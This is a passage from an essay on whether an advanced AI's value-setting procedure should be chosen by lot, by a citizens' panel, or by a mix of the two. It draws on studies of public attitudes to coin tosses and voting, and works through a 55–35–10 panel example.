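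Their explanation is that an abstract description makes people think about the goal of fairness, while a concrete one makes them think about the act of tossing a coin over someone's life. Another possibility is that "an equal chance" doesn't sound random to everybody. A student might have imagined the doctors making equal efforts to save both patients.

Pollsters could get very different levels of support for the same lottery depending on how they describe it. A large majority might agree that each shortlisted procedure should have an equal chance of guiding an advanced AI, yet a large majority might also oppose having an official pull the AI's procedure out of an urn. A government that relied on a poll with the first wording could lose its support on the day of the draw, when people saw the urn.

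People's objection to the coin is not that it is a bad lottery. Keren and Teigen told 242 participants that the doctors had already decided to use a random method, and offered four: tossing a coin, having a nurse draw a name blindly, choosing a room number at random, or asking the nurse to decide. Some participants ranked the methods by preference, others by fairness, and others by randomness. The coin ranked first on all three.

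Asking the nurse is the closest these experiments come to comparing a drawn outcome with a person who decides. The researchers counted it as an indirect random method because she has no special qualification and just happens to be there. Of the 81 people who ranked the methods by preference, 28 put the coin first and 24 put the nurse first. Only 6 made her their second choice, compared with 34 for the coin, so people either liked leaving the decision to her or rejected it. One nurse in an emergency is a poor model of a panel that hears evidence for several weekends. Still, a substantial minority preferred a person to a coin even when the person's only advantage was being able to think.

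Student samples are a weakness of this work, but a survey of the general public in Switzerland points the same way. The economists Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey asked a large representative sample about ways to decide where the country should store nuclear waste, a live issue at the time. Keren and Teigen report that only 26% found a lottery acceptable. More people accepted negotiation, a decision by foreign experts, and the existing method, which ended with a vote in parliament.

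### People who toss their own coins

People do sometimes use chance in their own affairs. In *Solve the dilemma by spinning a penny?*, Jaffé, Douneva and Greifeneder (2020) surveyed 461 German volunteers with an average age of about 51, and 46% had at some point tossed a coin to make a decision. Of these, 48% were willing to do it again, while only 6% of the others were willing to try it, so about a quarter of the whole group was willing. Those who were willing would use a coin late in the process, for easier decisions, and mostly for ones that affected nobody else. A draw for an AI's procedure fits only the first of these conditions, and only if it follows a long argument.

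Of these people, 55% said they had done what the coin indicated the last time they used one, 24% said they had done the opposite, and the rest had made no decision. Most had at some time felt something like relief or disappointment at the result, and 65% had suddenly known what they really wanted. Jaffé and colleagues call this using the coin as a catalyst. It works because the person tossing the coin can overrule it. People who lost a binding draw over an AI would feel the same disappointment but could not act on it.

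Some people are reluctant to use a coin even when they are free to overrule it. In a further study, Jaffé and colleagues had Swiss students describe a difficult decision they were facing. The researchers encouraged 106 of them to consider flipping a coin and stressed that the students would make the decision themselves, but 57% still declined.

There is also evidence that some people welcome chance. Jaffé and colleagues cite experiments in which participants preferred to randomise when they had to give a reward to only one of two equally deserving people, or choose where to send the runaway trolley in the philosophical thought experiment. They also cite an online study by the economist Steven Levitt, in which undecided people flipped a virtual coin. Those whose flip came up for making a change in their lives were more likely to have made it months later than those whose flip came up for carrying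 on as before.

An older experiment that Keren and Teigen discuss helps explain the difference. Participants imagined being the trustee of an estate who had to decide which of two daughters would get a valuable piano. Some 63% preferred to have somebody else toss a coin, and 29% preferred to decide themselves. People who face a painful choice may like a lottery because it spares them from making it, while observers may dislike it because they expect the person in charge to decide. If so, the organisers of a draw for an AI are badly placed to guess how the public would react, because the draw would spare the organisers a hard decision.

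### When a computer picks the rule

Economists have also studied how people behave when the stakes are real, by having either a vote or a computer pick a rule that affects participants' earnings. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 50 points, and if both defect, each gets 40. If only one defects, the defector gets 60 and the other gets 10. A player always earns more by defecting, 10 points more against a cooperator and 30 more against a defector, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

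The researchers put 276 Brown University students into groups of four to play ten rounds, changing partners within the group. The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner. The fine would cut that player's 60 points to 48, which makes cooperating the better reply to a cooperator. Defecting is still the better reply to a defector, so cooperating is the better choice only for someone who is about 94% sure that the partner will cooperate. The fine's effect therefore depends on whether players expect it to make others cooperate.

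After the vote, a computer decided at random whether to count it. If the computer counted the votes, the majority won, and ties were broken at random. If it ignored them, it imposed or withheld the fine at random. The students learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, then played ten more rounds. Some groups therefore played under a rule they had voted for, and others under the same rule imposed by lot.

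In the next round, 72% of players cooperated where the group had voted for the fine, and 50% where the computer had imposed it. That comparison is misleading because supporters of the fine were generally more cooperative, and they made up about three quarters of players in groups that adopted it by vote but only half in groups where the computer imposed it. But every player had voted, so Dal Bó and colleagues could compare players who had voted the same way.

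| Player's vote | Did the fine apply? | Cooperated when the votes decided | Cooperated when the computer decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | Yes | 82% of 55 | 58% of 33 |
| Against the fine | Yes | 41% of 17 | 42% of 31 |
| For the fine | No | 24% of 25 | 24% of 34 |
| Against the fine | No | 15% of 55 | 4% of 26 |

Supporters who got their way responded much better to a rule their group had chosen than to the same rule chosen at random by a computer. Dal Bó and colleagues calculate that the rule, a fine, raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when a vote introduced it and by 36 when the computer did, after adjusting for differences in who was in the groups. They call the 14-point difference an endogeneity premium. The premium is large, but most of the benefit came from the fine itself, even when chance had selected it.

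The two middle rows show the losers, players who voted for the fine and didn't get it or voted against it and did. In that first round, losers behaved almost identically whether the majority had outvoted them or a computer had disregarded their votes. Voting did make the winners more cooperative. However, the groups are small, and cooperation in a game is a poor measure of whether someone thinks a result is legitimate.

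In later rounds, opponents of the fine did cooperate more when it had come from a vote, but this was partly because they kept meeting supporters who were cooperating. The difference faded by the last few rounds.

Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the effect of voting on a rule comes from players learning that their partners probably favour it. They tested this with 148 more students, ignoring nearly all of their votes and telling some groups that at least two of their four members had supported the fine. Supporters in these groups cooperated 63% of the time under the imposed fine, compared with 82% under a voted one.

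### A reanalysis, and a task where voting made no difference

The original method requires knowing how people would have voted even when their votes aren't counted. *The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019) introduces a simpler method and applies it to the same data. In the groups that adopted the fine by vote, 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents cooperated. Three quarters of the members were supporters, so the average was 70%. But only 53% of all the voters in these groups and their counterparts had supported the fine. If supporters had made up 53% of the members, the average would have been 0.53 × 80 + 0.47 × 40, or about 61%. Where the computer had imposed the fine, 48% cooperated.

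The gap is therefore 13 points instead of the 22 that a raw comparison gives. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance is about 4%, or 7% if the calculation leaves out the later sessions in which players learned about one another's votes. This is good but not overwhelming evidence for an effect.

They then tried a different task, in which 216 students at the University of York added up sets of five two-digit numbers for 20 minutes, with the internet available as a distraction. The students first did this for a flat £8. In the second part, each group of three received either the flat payment again or 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups voted on the payment, and a computer chose at random for the others.

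When the computer chose how students were paid, those paid per answer got about 41 sums right and those paid a flat amount got 21. But among students who had voted on their pay, those paid per answer got only 3.5 more right after the same correction for who had voted for what, a difference that could easily be chance.

The researchers favour the explanation that being able to vote matters when people's earnings depend on what others do. A vote can convince players that everybody will cooperate, and nobody needed convincing in the adding task. They point out that another experiment, in which students' pay depended on one another's results, did find that voting affected their work.

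Another difference between the experiments is that players in the prisoner's dilemma's imposed groups had voted and then learned that a computer had ignored their votes, while the York students whose pay a computer chose had never voted. Some of the effect in the earlier experiment could be annoyance at a wasted vote, and the researchers themselves raise this possibility about the original design. For an AI, this would be a reason not to hold a public vote on the shortlist and then draw a procedure by lot regardless of the result.

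Other experiments have also given mixed results. *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (Markussen and Tyran, 2023) reviewed studies of whether groups cooperate more under rules they have chosen. Many found that they did, and some found no difference. The published version, *A Dividend of Democracy* (2025), concludes that the benefit "cannot be considered a stylized fact", meaning a regularity economists can take for granted. Voting seems to make people see a policy as more legitimate in some cultures but not in others. A worldwide decision about an AI would involve all of these cultures, so the same method could increase perceived legitimacy in some countries but not in others.

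Even if an AI is powerful enough to carry out its procedure whatever people think, cooperation matters earlier, when governments and developers have agreed on a method but nobody has built the system. A developer who expects rivals to break the agreement has a reason to break it first, much like a player who expects the partner to defect. A result would be more likely to hold if the parties believed the others would stick to it. The results of the game suggest that a vote helps with this more than a random choice does, if the winning side is large enough. However, Dal Bó and colleagues say it is unclear whether their finding applies at the level of a state or nation, and an agreement among rival powers is even less like a game played by students.

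### Decisions by drawn panels

These experiments compare drawing the outcome with a vote by everyone affected, which is a referendum rather than a panel's decision. A person who is not on the panel has not voted, so her position is closer to that of the players whose rule came from a computer. Her reaction depends on what she thinks of the panel's members.

Political scientists have mostly studied this question through surveys. In 2023, Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues published a survey of people in 15 Western European countries about citizens' assemblies selected by lot. Support was strongest among people who had less education, felt unsure of their own political competence, or were hostile to political elites. But support also depended on whether respondents expected an assembly to reach conclusions they liked. Support given for that reason doesn't show how people would react to a decision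 they disliked.

Research on political decisions in general has found the same tendency. A Swedish team led by Peter Esaiasson concluded in 2019, after a long series of experiments, that by far the strongest influence on whether people accept a decision is whether they like its content, and that how the authorities reached it matters much less. If this is also true of decisions about AI, the choice between drawing a panel and drawing the procedure itself would affect losers' reactions less than it affects the strength of the arguments organisers can give them.

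James Pow and colleagues argued in 2020 that members of the public judge a panel more legitimate when they see its members as people like themselves. This would be hard to achieve with a panel drawn from the whole world. Even if the draw was perfectly fair, a panel of 1,000 people would probably include at most one Bolivian, so a farmer in Bolivia may see little of himself in it.

Choosing an idealization procedure by drawing deliberators also requires the panel's decision to bind, but most people seem to want panels only to advise. Saskia Goldberg tested this in her 2021 article *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative* with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare descriptions whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can see which features sway them. People who had not taken part in such a forum preferred one that was advisory and highly representative. A panel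 that settled an AI's value target would be representative if organisers ran it well, but it would have far more power than these respondents wanted to give.

In a survey experiment in Belgium, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere compared a panel's advice with an ordinary decision by elected representatives. The government gained political support if it adopted the panel's recommendations in full, but if it did not adopt them, it had less support than if it had never asked. A developer who convened an advisory panel on idealization and then chose another procedure might likewise be worse off than one who had consulted nobody. This would put pressure on developers to treat the advice as binding, whatever they had announced.

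People's preference for panels that advise over panels that decide seems hard to reconcile with the coin-toss results. They object to coins because a coin can't weigh reasons, but they also hesitate to give the final word to a panel, which can. They probably have someone else in mind for it, such as a parliament that voters can remove. In the Swiss survey, too, a familiar method that ended in parliament did well. There is no such body for an AI meant to serve the whole world, so respondents who reject both an urn and a binding panel may be asking for an institution that doesn't exist. A survey would need to offer the available alternatives, including leaving the matter to the developer.

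### One draw with no second chance

People who take part in repeated lotteries want the results to even out. Huesch and Brady (2010), in *Allowing repeat winners*, asked 261 people, mostly Duke University students, about two raffles, each with a $50 prize, held one after the other among ten players. The winner of the first raffle could enter the second under one design but not under the other. Each player wins $10 on average under both designs, and the chance of winning at least once is 19% if the first winner can enter again and 20% if not. Yet 78% preferred to exclude the earlier winner when they imagined taking part, and 75% did when they imagined other people playing.

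They may have been thinking of fairness, or of their own slightly better odds once somebody else had won. Either way, most of them didn't want one person to win twice while others got nothing. If a draw fixes a lasting value target, the winners get everything and the losers get no second raffle. None of the coin-toss stories has this feature to the same degree, though a crash victim's death is just as final for that person.

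In the hospital experiments, the participants were observers with nothing at stake, so critics could say that real patients would have felt differently. Huesch and Brady found some evidence against this objection, because imagining oneself as a player barely changed the preferred design. But the prize was a hypothetical $50. It's hard to believe that someone who expected an AI to end her way of life would judge a lottery as calmly as an onlooker.

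### Asking the same people about both lots

None of these studies asked the same respondents about both a drawn panel and a drawn outcome. Comparing the Swiss figure of 26% with a figure for citizens' assemblies would prove little, because the respondents, questions and stakes all differ. A direct test would not be difficult to run, and the existing results show what it must include.

Researchers would explain two or three idealization procedures, ask each respondent which one she preferred, and then tell her that another had won. Half the respondents would read that a panel of 1,001 people had chosen it, and the rest that an official had drawn it from an urn. The description of the urn should be concrete, because the phrase "an equal chance" might more than double support for the draw. Further groups could read that the developer had chosen the procedure, or that the decision had been postponed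 for ten years. Keren and Teigen studied emergencies in which nobody could wait, and they think people who can't decide naturally put off less urgent decisions.

If 26% of losers accepted the urn and 36% accepted the panel, researchers would need about 330 losers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The evidence on culture suggests they should also compare countries, which would take many times that number. Using students would cost less but would repeat the main weakness of the earlier work.

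The hardest part of studying reactions to such a lottery would be explaining the idealization procedures, because most respondents would be meeting them for the first time, whereas everybody understands a hospital bed or a piano. Someone who learned about coherent extrapolated volition five minutes ago is unlikely to mind much when it loses, and researchers might mistake her indifference for acceptance of the lottery. They could reduce this problem by recruiting people who already hold firm views, such as religious believers who object to a machine predicting what their wiser selves would want, and asking them about a draw that their side has lost.

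Even then, respondents would be reacting to a story. The students in the prisoner's dilemma had real money at stake, about $25 each, and players on the losing side behaved the same whether the decision had been made by a vote or a computer. If people on the losing side of a decision about AI were equally indifferent to the method, organisers could choose on other grounds between drawing a panel and drawing the procedure itself. But the result may not carry over, because $25 is a small sum and the students could go home half an hour later.

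## Can the two methods be combined?

Organisers can let a panel make part of the decision and leave the rest to chance, and how they divide it substantially affects each procedure's odds of being chosen. Suppose that, after hearing the evidence, 55 members of a 100-person panel favour coherent extrapolated volition, 35 favour a long deliberation and 10 favour Christiano's procedure. The table shows the results of four combinations for this panel, assuming that members vote for their favourites.

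| Combination | Coherent extrapolated volition (55) | Long deliberation (35) | Christiano's procedure (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel sets a shortlist, lot picks: all three approved | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The same, but the panel rejects Christiano's procedure | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Panel decides by majority, lot only if it cannot rank: it can | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, but it reports that it cannot rank the top two | 50% | 50% | 0% |
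| Lot with chances proportional to votes | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Four panels of 25 decide, lot picks one verdict | 89% | 11% | almost 0% |

### A panel sets the shortlist and a lot picks from it

1. Organisers collect the idealization procedures that people have worked out in enough detail to build.
2. The panel hears evidence and votes on whether each one would be acceptable to impose on everybody.
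3. Any procedure that two thirds of the members approve goes on the shortlist.
4. An official draws one procedure from the shortlist, each with the same chance.

Florence chose its government in much this way in the 14th century. According to Elster, local bodies nominated several thousand citizens every few years, and a committee of 144 voted on each in secret. The names that won two-thirds approval went into bags, and every two months officials drew a new government from them. Nobody published the list of approved names, so rejected citizens could go on hoping to be drawn, which probably kept some of them from making trouble.

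Members can approve procedures other than their favourite, so the 55–35–10 split doesn't determine the shortlist. But they may have a motive to refuse. Under a two-thirds rule, any 34 members can keep a procedure off the list, so the 55 could reject both rivals and the 35 could reject coherent extrapolated volition in return, leaving the shortlist empty. If approval took only a simple majority, the 55 could admit their favourite alone, and the lottery would have only one possible result. The combination works only if members are willing to approve acceptable procedures that they would rather see lose.

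Panelists might also approve a doubtful procedure because it would probably not be drawn, though on a list of three it has one chance in three. The Florentine writer Leonardo Bruni complained of similar carelessness in the early 15th century, saying that people took less care over names for a future draw than over filling an office at once.

If the panel approves all three procedures, organisers can tell both the 35 and the 10 that most of the panel found their procedure acceptable and that it had the same chance as the winner. No other combination gives organisers so good an answer for the 10. If the panel rejected their procedure, organisers can give them the panel's reasons. The 55 have a grievance, since they are more than half the panel and the procedure they wanted, coherent extrapolated volition, had only a one-in-three chance. If Christiano's procedure were drawn, 90 of the 100 members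 would not get the procedure they preferred.

This is more legitimate than a bare draw because a cross-section of people, not just a company, has vouched for every option. It also provides a contrastive reason for choosing the winner over any option the panel rejected, but not over the other options that survived. Stone's test may favour reasoning while the panel screens for defects and a lot for the final choice. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, reviewing Stone's book, called its master principles excessively abstract, and a general rule about lotteries does give little guidance until somebody decides which step to apply it to.

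### The panel decides, and a lot settles only what it cannot rank

1. The panel narrows the list to two or three finalists.
2. Each member states in secret whether the reasons she has heard favour one of them.
3. If most members say yes, the panel votes and the majority's choice wins.
4. If most say no, an official draws one of the finalists.

In the example, 55 members think coherent extrapolated volition is best, so it wins without a lottery. Members can disagree even when each has a firm ranking, so disagreement doesn't mean they can't rank the options. The 35 and the 10 who preferred other procedures can be told only what the losers in any panel can be told, that people who shared their view took part and failed to persuade the rest.

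The rule also gives the losing side a reason to say they can't rank the finalists even when they can. If the 35 say this, and the 10 do too because a long deliberation is their second choice, they need only six more members to force a draw, which would raise the long deliberation's chance from zero to one half. The 55 have an incentive to claim more certainty than they feel. Organisers could ask the question before anyone knows how the votes stand, but after several weekends of talking, members will have a fair idea. Requiring a two-thirds majority and drawing lots whenever no option reaches it would be worse, because the 35 could then force a draw by refusing to change their votes.

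An exact tie is less open to abuse. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, lists several democratic theorists who would settle tied votes by lot, and cites Barbara Goodwin's book *Justice by Lottery* for examples of places that do so. But equal numbers on each side are not evidence that their reasons are equally good.

The combinations offer their strongest case for a lot when a panel sincerely reports that it can't rank the finalists. Elster's conditions then seem to hold, and the panel has visibly tried to choose without a lottery. Organisers could tell the losers that 100 people looked for a reason to prefer one finalist and most found none. The losers might reply that the panel had only a few weekends to look.

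### A lot with chances proportional to the panel's votes

Each member writes her favourite on a ballot, and an official draws one ballot, which decides. This is lottery voting, confined to a panel.

In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (1984), Amar proposed lottery voting for electing a legislature district by district. Over many districts the luck evens out, and minorities win roughly their share of the chamber. Amar rejected the method for choosing a governor, because one person can't be a cross-section of the electorate. If 2% of people vote for eccentrics, "one eccentric among fifty assembly members cannot work serious harm", but an eccentric governor could paralyse the state. An AI's value target is much more like a governor than a seat in an assembly.

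He also rejected it for votes on single issues, since the losers could bring their proposal back the next day and hope for better luck. A ban on doing so would be hard to police, because somebody would have to decide how much a proposal must change to count as new. If the AI's procedure is irreversible, the losers can't try again, but that is hardly a reason to favour the lottery.

Saunders extends lottery voting to direct decisions, which he compares with a rescue in which someone can save either one person or five others. The philosopher John Taurek would toss a coin. T. M. Scanlon would save the five, because the extra people could reasonably object to a method that gives their presence no weight. Others would hold a weighted lottery, which gives the five a chance of five in six. A panel has the same three options: an equal draw, majority rule or proportional chances. Saunders finds weighted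 chances more reasonable in politics than in rescues, partly because voters want their views to count as well as to get their way.

But he recommends lottery voting only where some minority would otherwise lose every time and no option is terrible, and he thinks it is easier to justify when the stakes are fairly small and people trust one another. Religious communities that expect to lose every global vote about an AI's values are such a minority, but the stakes in choosing those values are very high.

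Proportional chances change how a panel argues. Under majority rule, 55 members of a panel of 100 can stop listening to the rest if they are sure of one another's votes. When one ballot drawn at random decides, each member they win or lose changes their chance by a percentage point. Saunders imagines a group that begins split 90 to 10 and ends at 60 to 40. The smaller side was clearly more persuasive, but it would still lose a majority vote. Drawing one ballot also means that splitting a procedure into several versions doesn't change its total chance, because 55 ballots spread over three versions still give a 55% chance that one of them wins.

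When 100 people are drawn and one of their votes is then drawn to decide, the size of the panel no longer reduces the role of luck. If members vote for what they favoured beforehand, the odds of each outcome are the same as with a panel of one, so the other 99 matter only through what they say in the discussion. Saunders (2011), in *Combining Lotteries and Voting*, briefly raises this combination. He strongly prefers drawing a ballot after the vote to naming the decider beforehand, since a person known to be decisive is exposed to threats and bribes and is more likely to serve her own interests. Critics in the comments objected that some decisions would still fall to extremists or to people who were mentally ill.

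Requiring a minimum vote share would screen out the oddest ballots. Amar suggests 1%, mainly to stop people voting for themselves, and Saunders suggests 10%. Christiano's procedure just meets Saunders's threshold, but if it lost one supporter, its chance of being drawn would fall from 10% to zero.

Organisers can tell the 35 that they could easily have won. They can say the same to the 10, but a one-in-ten chance may be too small for Spiekermann's standard. Each ballot also has an author, so organisers could publish her reasons for preferring that procedure, but they could not explain why her reasons outweighed everyone else's.

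### Bargaining before the draw

Moral philosophers have proposed something similar for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) describe an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

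Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pork pie she would enjoy most. Another 30 also count pigs but not clams, and want linguine with clams. Ten count all animals and want lentil curry, and 20 hold that eating pork is always wrong but allow either of the other dishes. The largest bloc wants the pie, while the linguine is the dish the most delegates permit. They think the curry would probably win, because no delegate objects to it strongly and the others could gain by trading.

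The same could happen on a panel choosing an idealization procedure. Suppose a member proposes a compromise, such as a century of public debate before any extrapolation begins, and every member values it 60% as much as her favourite procedure and sees no value in the rival procedures. Under majority rule, the 55 would refuse because they are certain to win. Under proportional chances, the 55 expect only 55% of the value of their favourite, the 35 expect 35% and the 10 expect 10%, so everyone does better by accepting the compromise.

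Saunders reports the opposite worry, that nobody will accept a compromise while she has a chance of getting everything she wants. Which effect is stronger depends on whether members keep their promises. Once all 100 have agreed on the compromise, any member who secretly votes for her old favourite moves one percentage point of probability from an option she values at 60% to one she values at 100%. Every member has this incentive, and if they all act on it, the ballots return to 55, 35 and 10. Elster, who thinks the arguments against lottery voting are stronger overall, counts it in the method's favour that nobody gains by misreporting her first choice, but the same property makes the deal fragile. Saunders suggests public voting, which would let members hold one another to their word but would also let a briber check that the people he paid had voted as agreed.

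Newberry and Ord remove the luck by having imaginary delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide the outcome, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Imaginary delegates can't find this out, but organisers who tried it with real people would have to lie to them, and the result would have little legitimacy once the losers learned of it.

If their parliament makes many small decisions separately, it can make a series of choices that is worse than some other series according to every theory. Deciding everything at once avoids this problem but is too complicated to carry out. Choosing an idealization procedure is close to deciding everything at once, so a panel would avoid that problem but would have to deal with the complexity.

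An AI could also divide the available resources among the procedures instead of giving each a chance of being drawn. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who split their money among charities in proportion to their confidence in the moral theories that recommend each one. An AI might similarly devote 55% of the resources to one procedure, 35% to another and 10% to the last. Everyone would get something, but the procedures would have to be able to run side by side. A long deliberation meant to keep humanity's options open could not do so while another procedure was permanently reshaping more than half the world.

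### Several panels decide and a lot picks one verdict

Organisers could also divide the 100 members at random into four panels of 25. The panels meet separately, and each adopts the procedure that gets the most votes. An official then draws one panel by lot, and that panel's choice is binding.

If members vote as they would have in a single group of 100, each panel has about an 89% chance of choosing coherent extrapolated volition and an 11% chance of choosing the long deliberation. Drawing one of the four panels at random leaves these odds unchanged, so the outcome is as uncertain as if organisers had convened only one panel of 25. Combining the methods therefore leaves more to chance than letting all 100 vote together.

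In return, organisers get some protection against bribery, because a briber would have to reach all four panels or bribe one and hope it is drawn. They also learn whether panels that discuss the question separately reach the same verdict. If all four agree, the draw doesn't affect the outcome, and organisers can tell the losers that no panel took their side. If one dissents, drawing a panel at random is hard to justify, because organisers could instead count the verdicts or bring everyone together to find out why they differed.

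The 35 do reasonably well if a panel sides with them, since they can read its report and know that it had one chance in four of deciding. The 10 get almost nothing, because their procedure has practically no chance of being chosen, and nearly one time in five at least one panel would contain none of them and so have nobody to argue for their procedure from conviction.

### Can a panel authorise a draw?

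If a company chose its AI's procedure by lot, people would have reason to suspect that it liked the odds of getting the procedure it wanted. They would have less reason to suspect a panel drawn from the public, which could also say that it had tried to decide before drawing lots.

A panel drawn by lot can pass on only the authority it has, so anyone who accepts Lafont's objection to binding panels will object just as much to a panel that binds everyone to a draw. People outside the panel would have to defer to it on somewhat less, though, since they need only accept that the finalists are decent and that nobody can rank them. Saunders cites the political theorist Robert Goodin's view that the winner of a tie-breaking lot may be legitimate but is no more democratic than the loser, because democratic standing comes from votes. On that view, if Christiano's procedure won ten votes in a hundred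 and a proportional draw then picked it, it would have only the democratic standing that those ten votes gave it.

The woman in Lagos would still get no reason why the final procedure was picked over the others in the draw. But a panel would add a reason for using a lot on that question, and reasons for everything it settled beforehand. This is a real gain if the panel has thrown out bad procedures, but a small one if it has only repeated the organisers' opinion that the options are hard to compare.

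Whether deliberators may leave the choice to chance depends partly on their instructions. The jurors who tossed coins had no rule that allowed it. Under an old legal maxim, someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it further. Organisers could meet that objection by writing the lot into the panel's terms before they draw its members.

A panel that is allowed to draw lots might still use a draw to avoid deciding. Most people in the piano experiment wanted to be spared the decision, and panelists choosing a future for humanity would have far more blame to avoid. Organisers could make each member write down a ranking and her reasons before anyone may propose a draw. A member with a ranking could still vote for a lot because she thinks a minority deserves a chance. She wouldn't be shirking, since she has made a judgement about fairness, but she should give that as her reason, because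 it would be false for her to claim that reasons had run out.

A panel could also set a date, before the draw, for reviewing the winning procedure. Saunders similarly proposes that voters choose a policy and, at the same time, how long it will be protected from challenge. Since nobody knows who will win, each voter has to balance the risk of being stuck with a policy she dislikes against the security she would want for her own. A review date would also answer Amar's worry about losers who challenge the result the next day. It would help only if the winning procedure's results could still be changed by then.

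### What no combination removes

Even when a panel approves the shortlist, organisers must first decide which proposals are detailed enough to consider. Panelists could add procedures of their own, but few would be able to work one out in a few weekends. Newberry and Ord rely on common sense to determine what comes before their imaginary parliament, and Saunders says that agenda-setting needs much more thought before anyone uses lottery voting.

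Mixing the methods gives organisers another choice they could abuse. With the same 100 panel members, the chance that coherent extrapolated volition wins ranges from 33% to 100%, depending on the combination and how the panel uses it. A company that had seen opinion polls could pick majority rule if its favourite was popular and an equal draw if it was not. To prevent this, organisers would have to fix the combination, the thresholds and the panel size before anybody could measure opinion, which may mean before most people have heard of the options.
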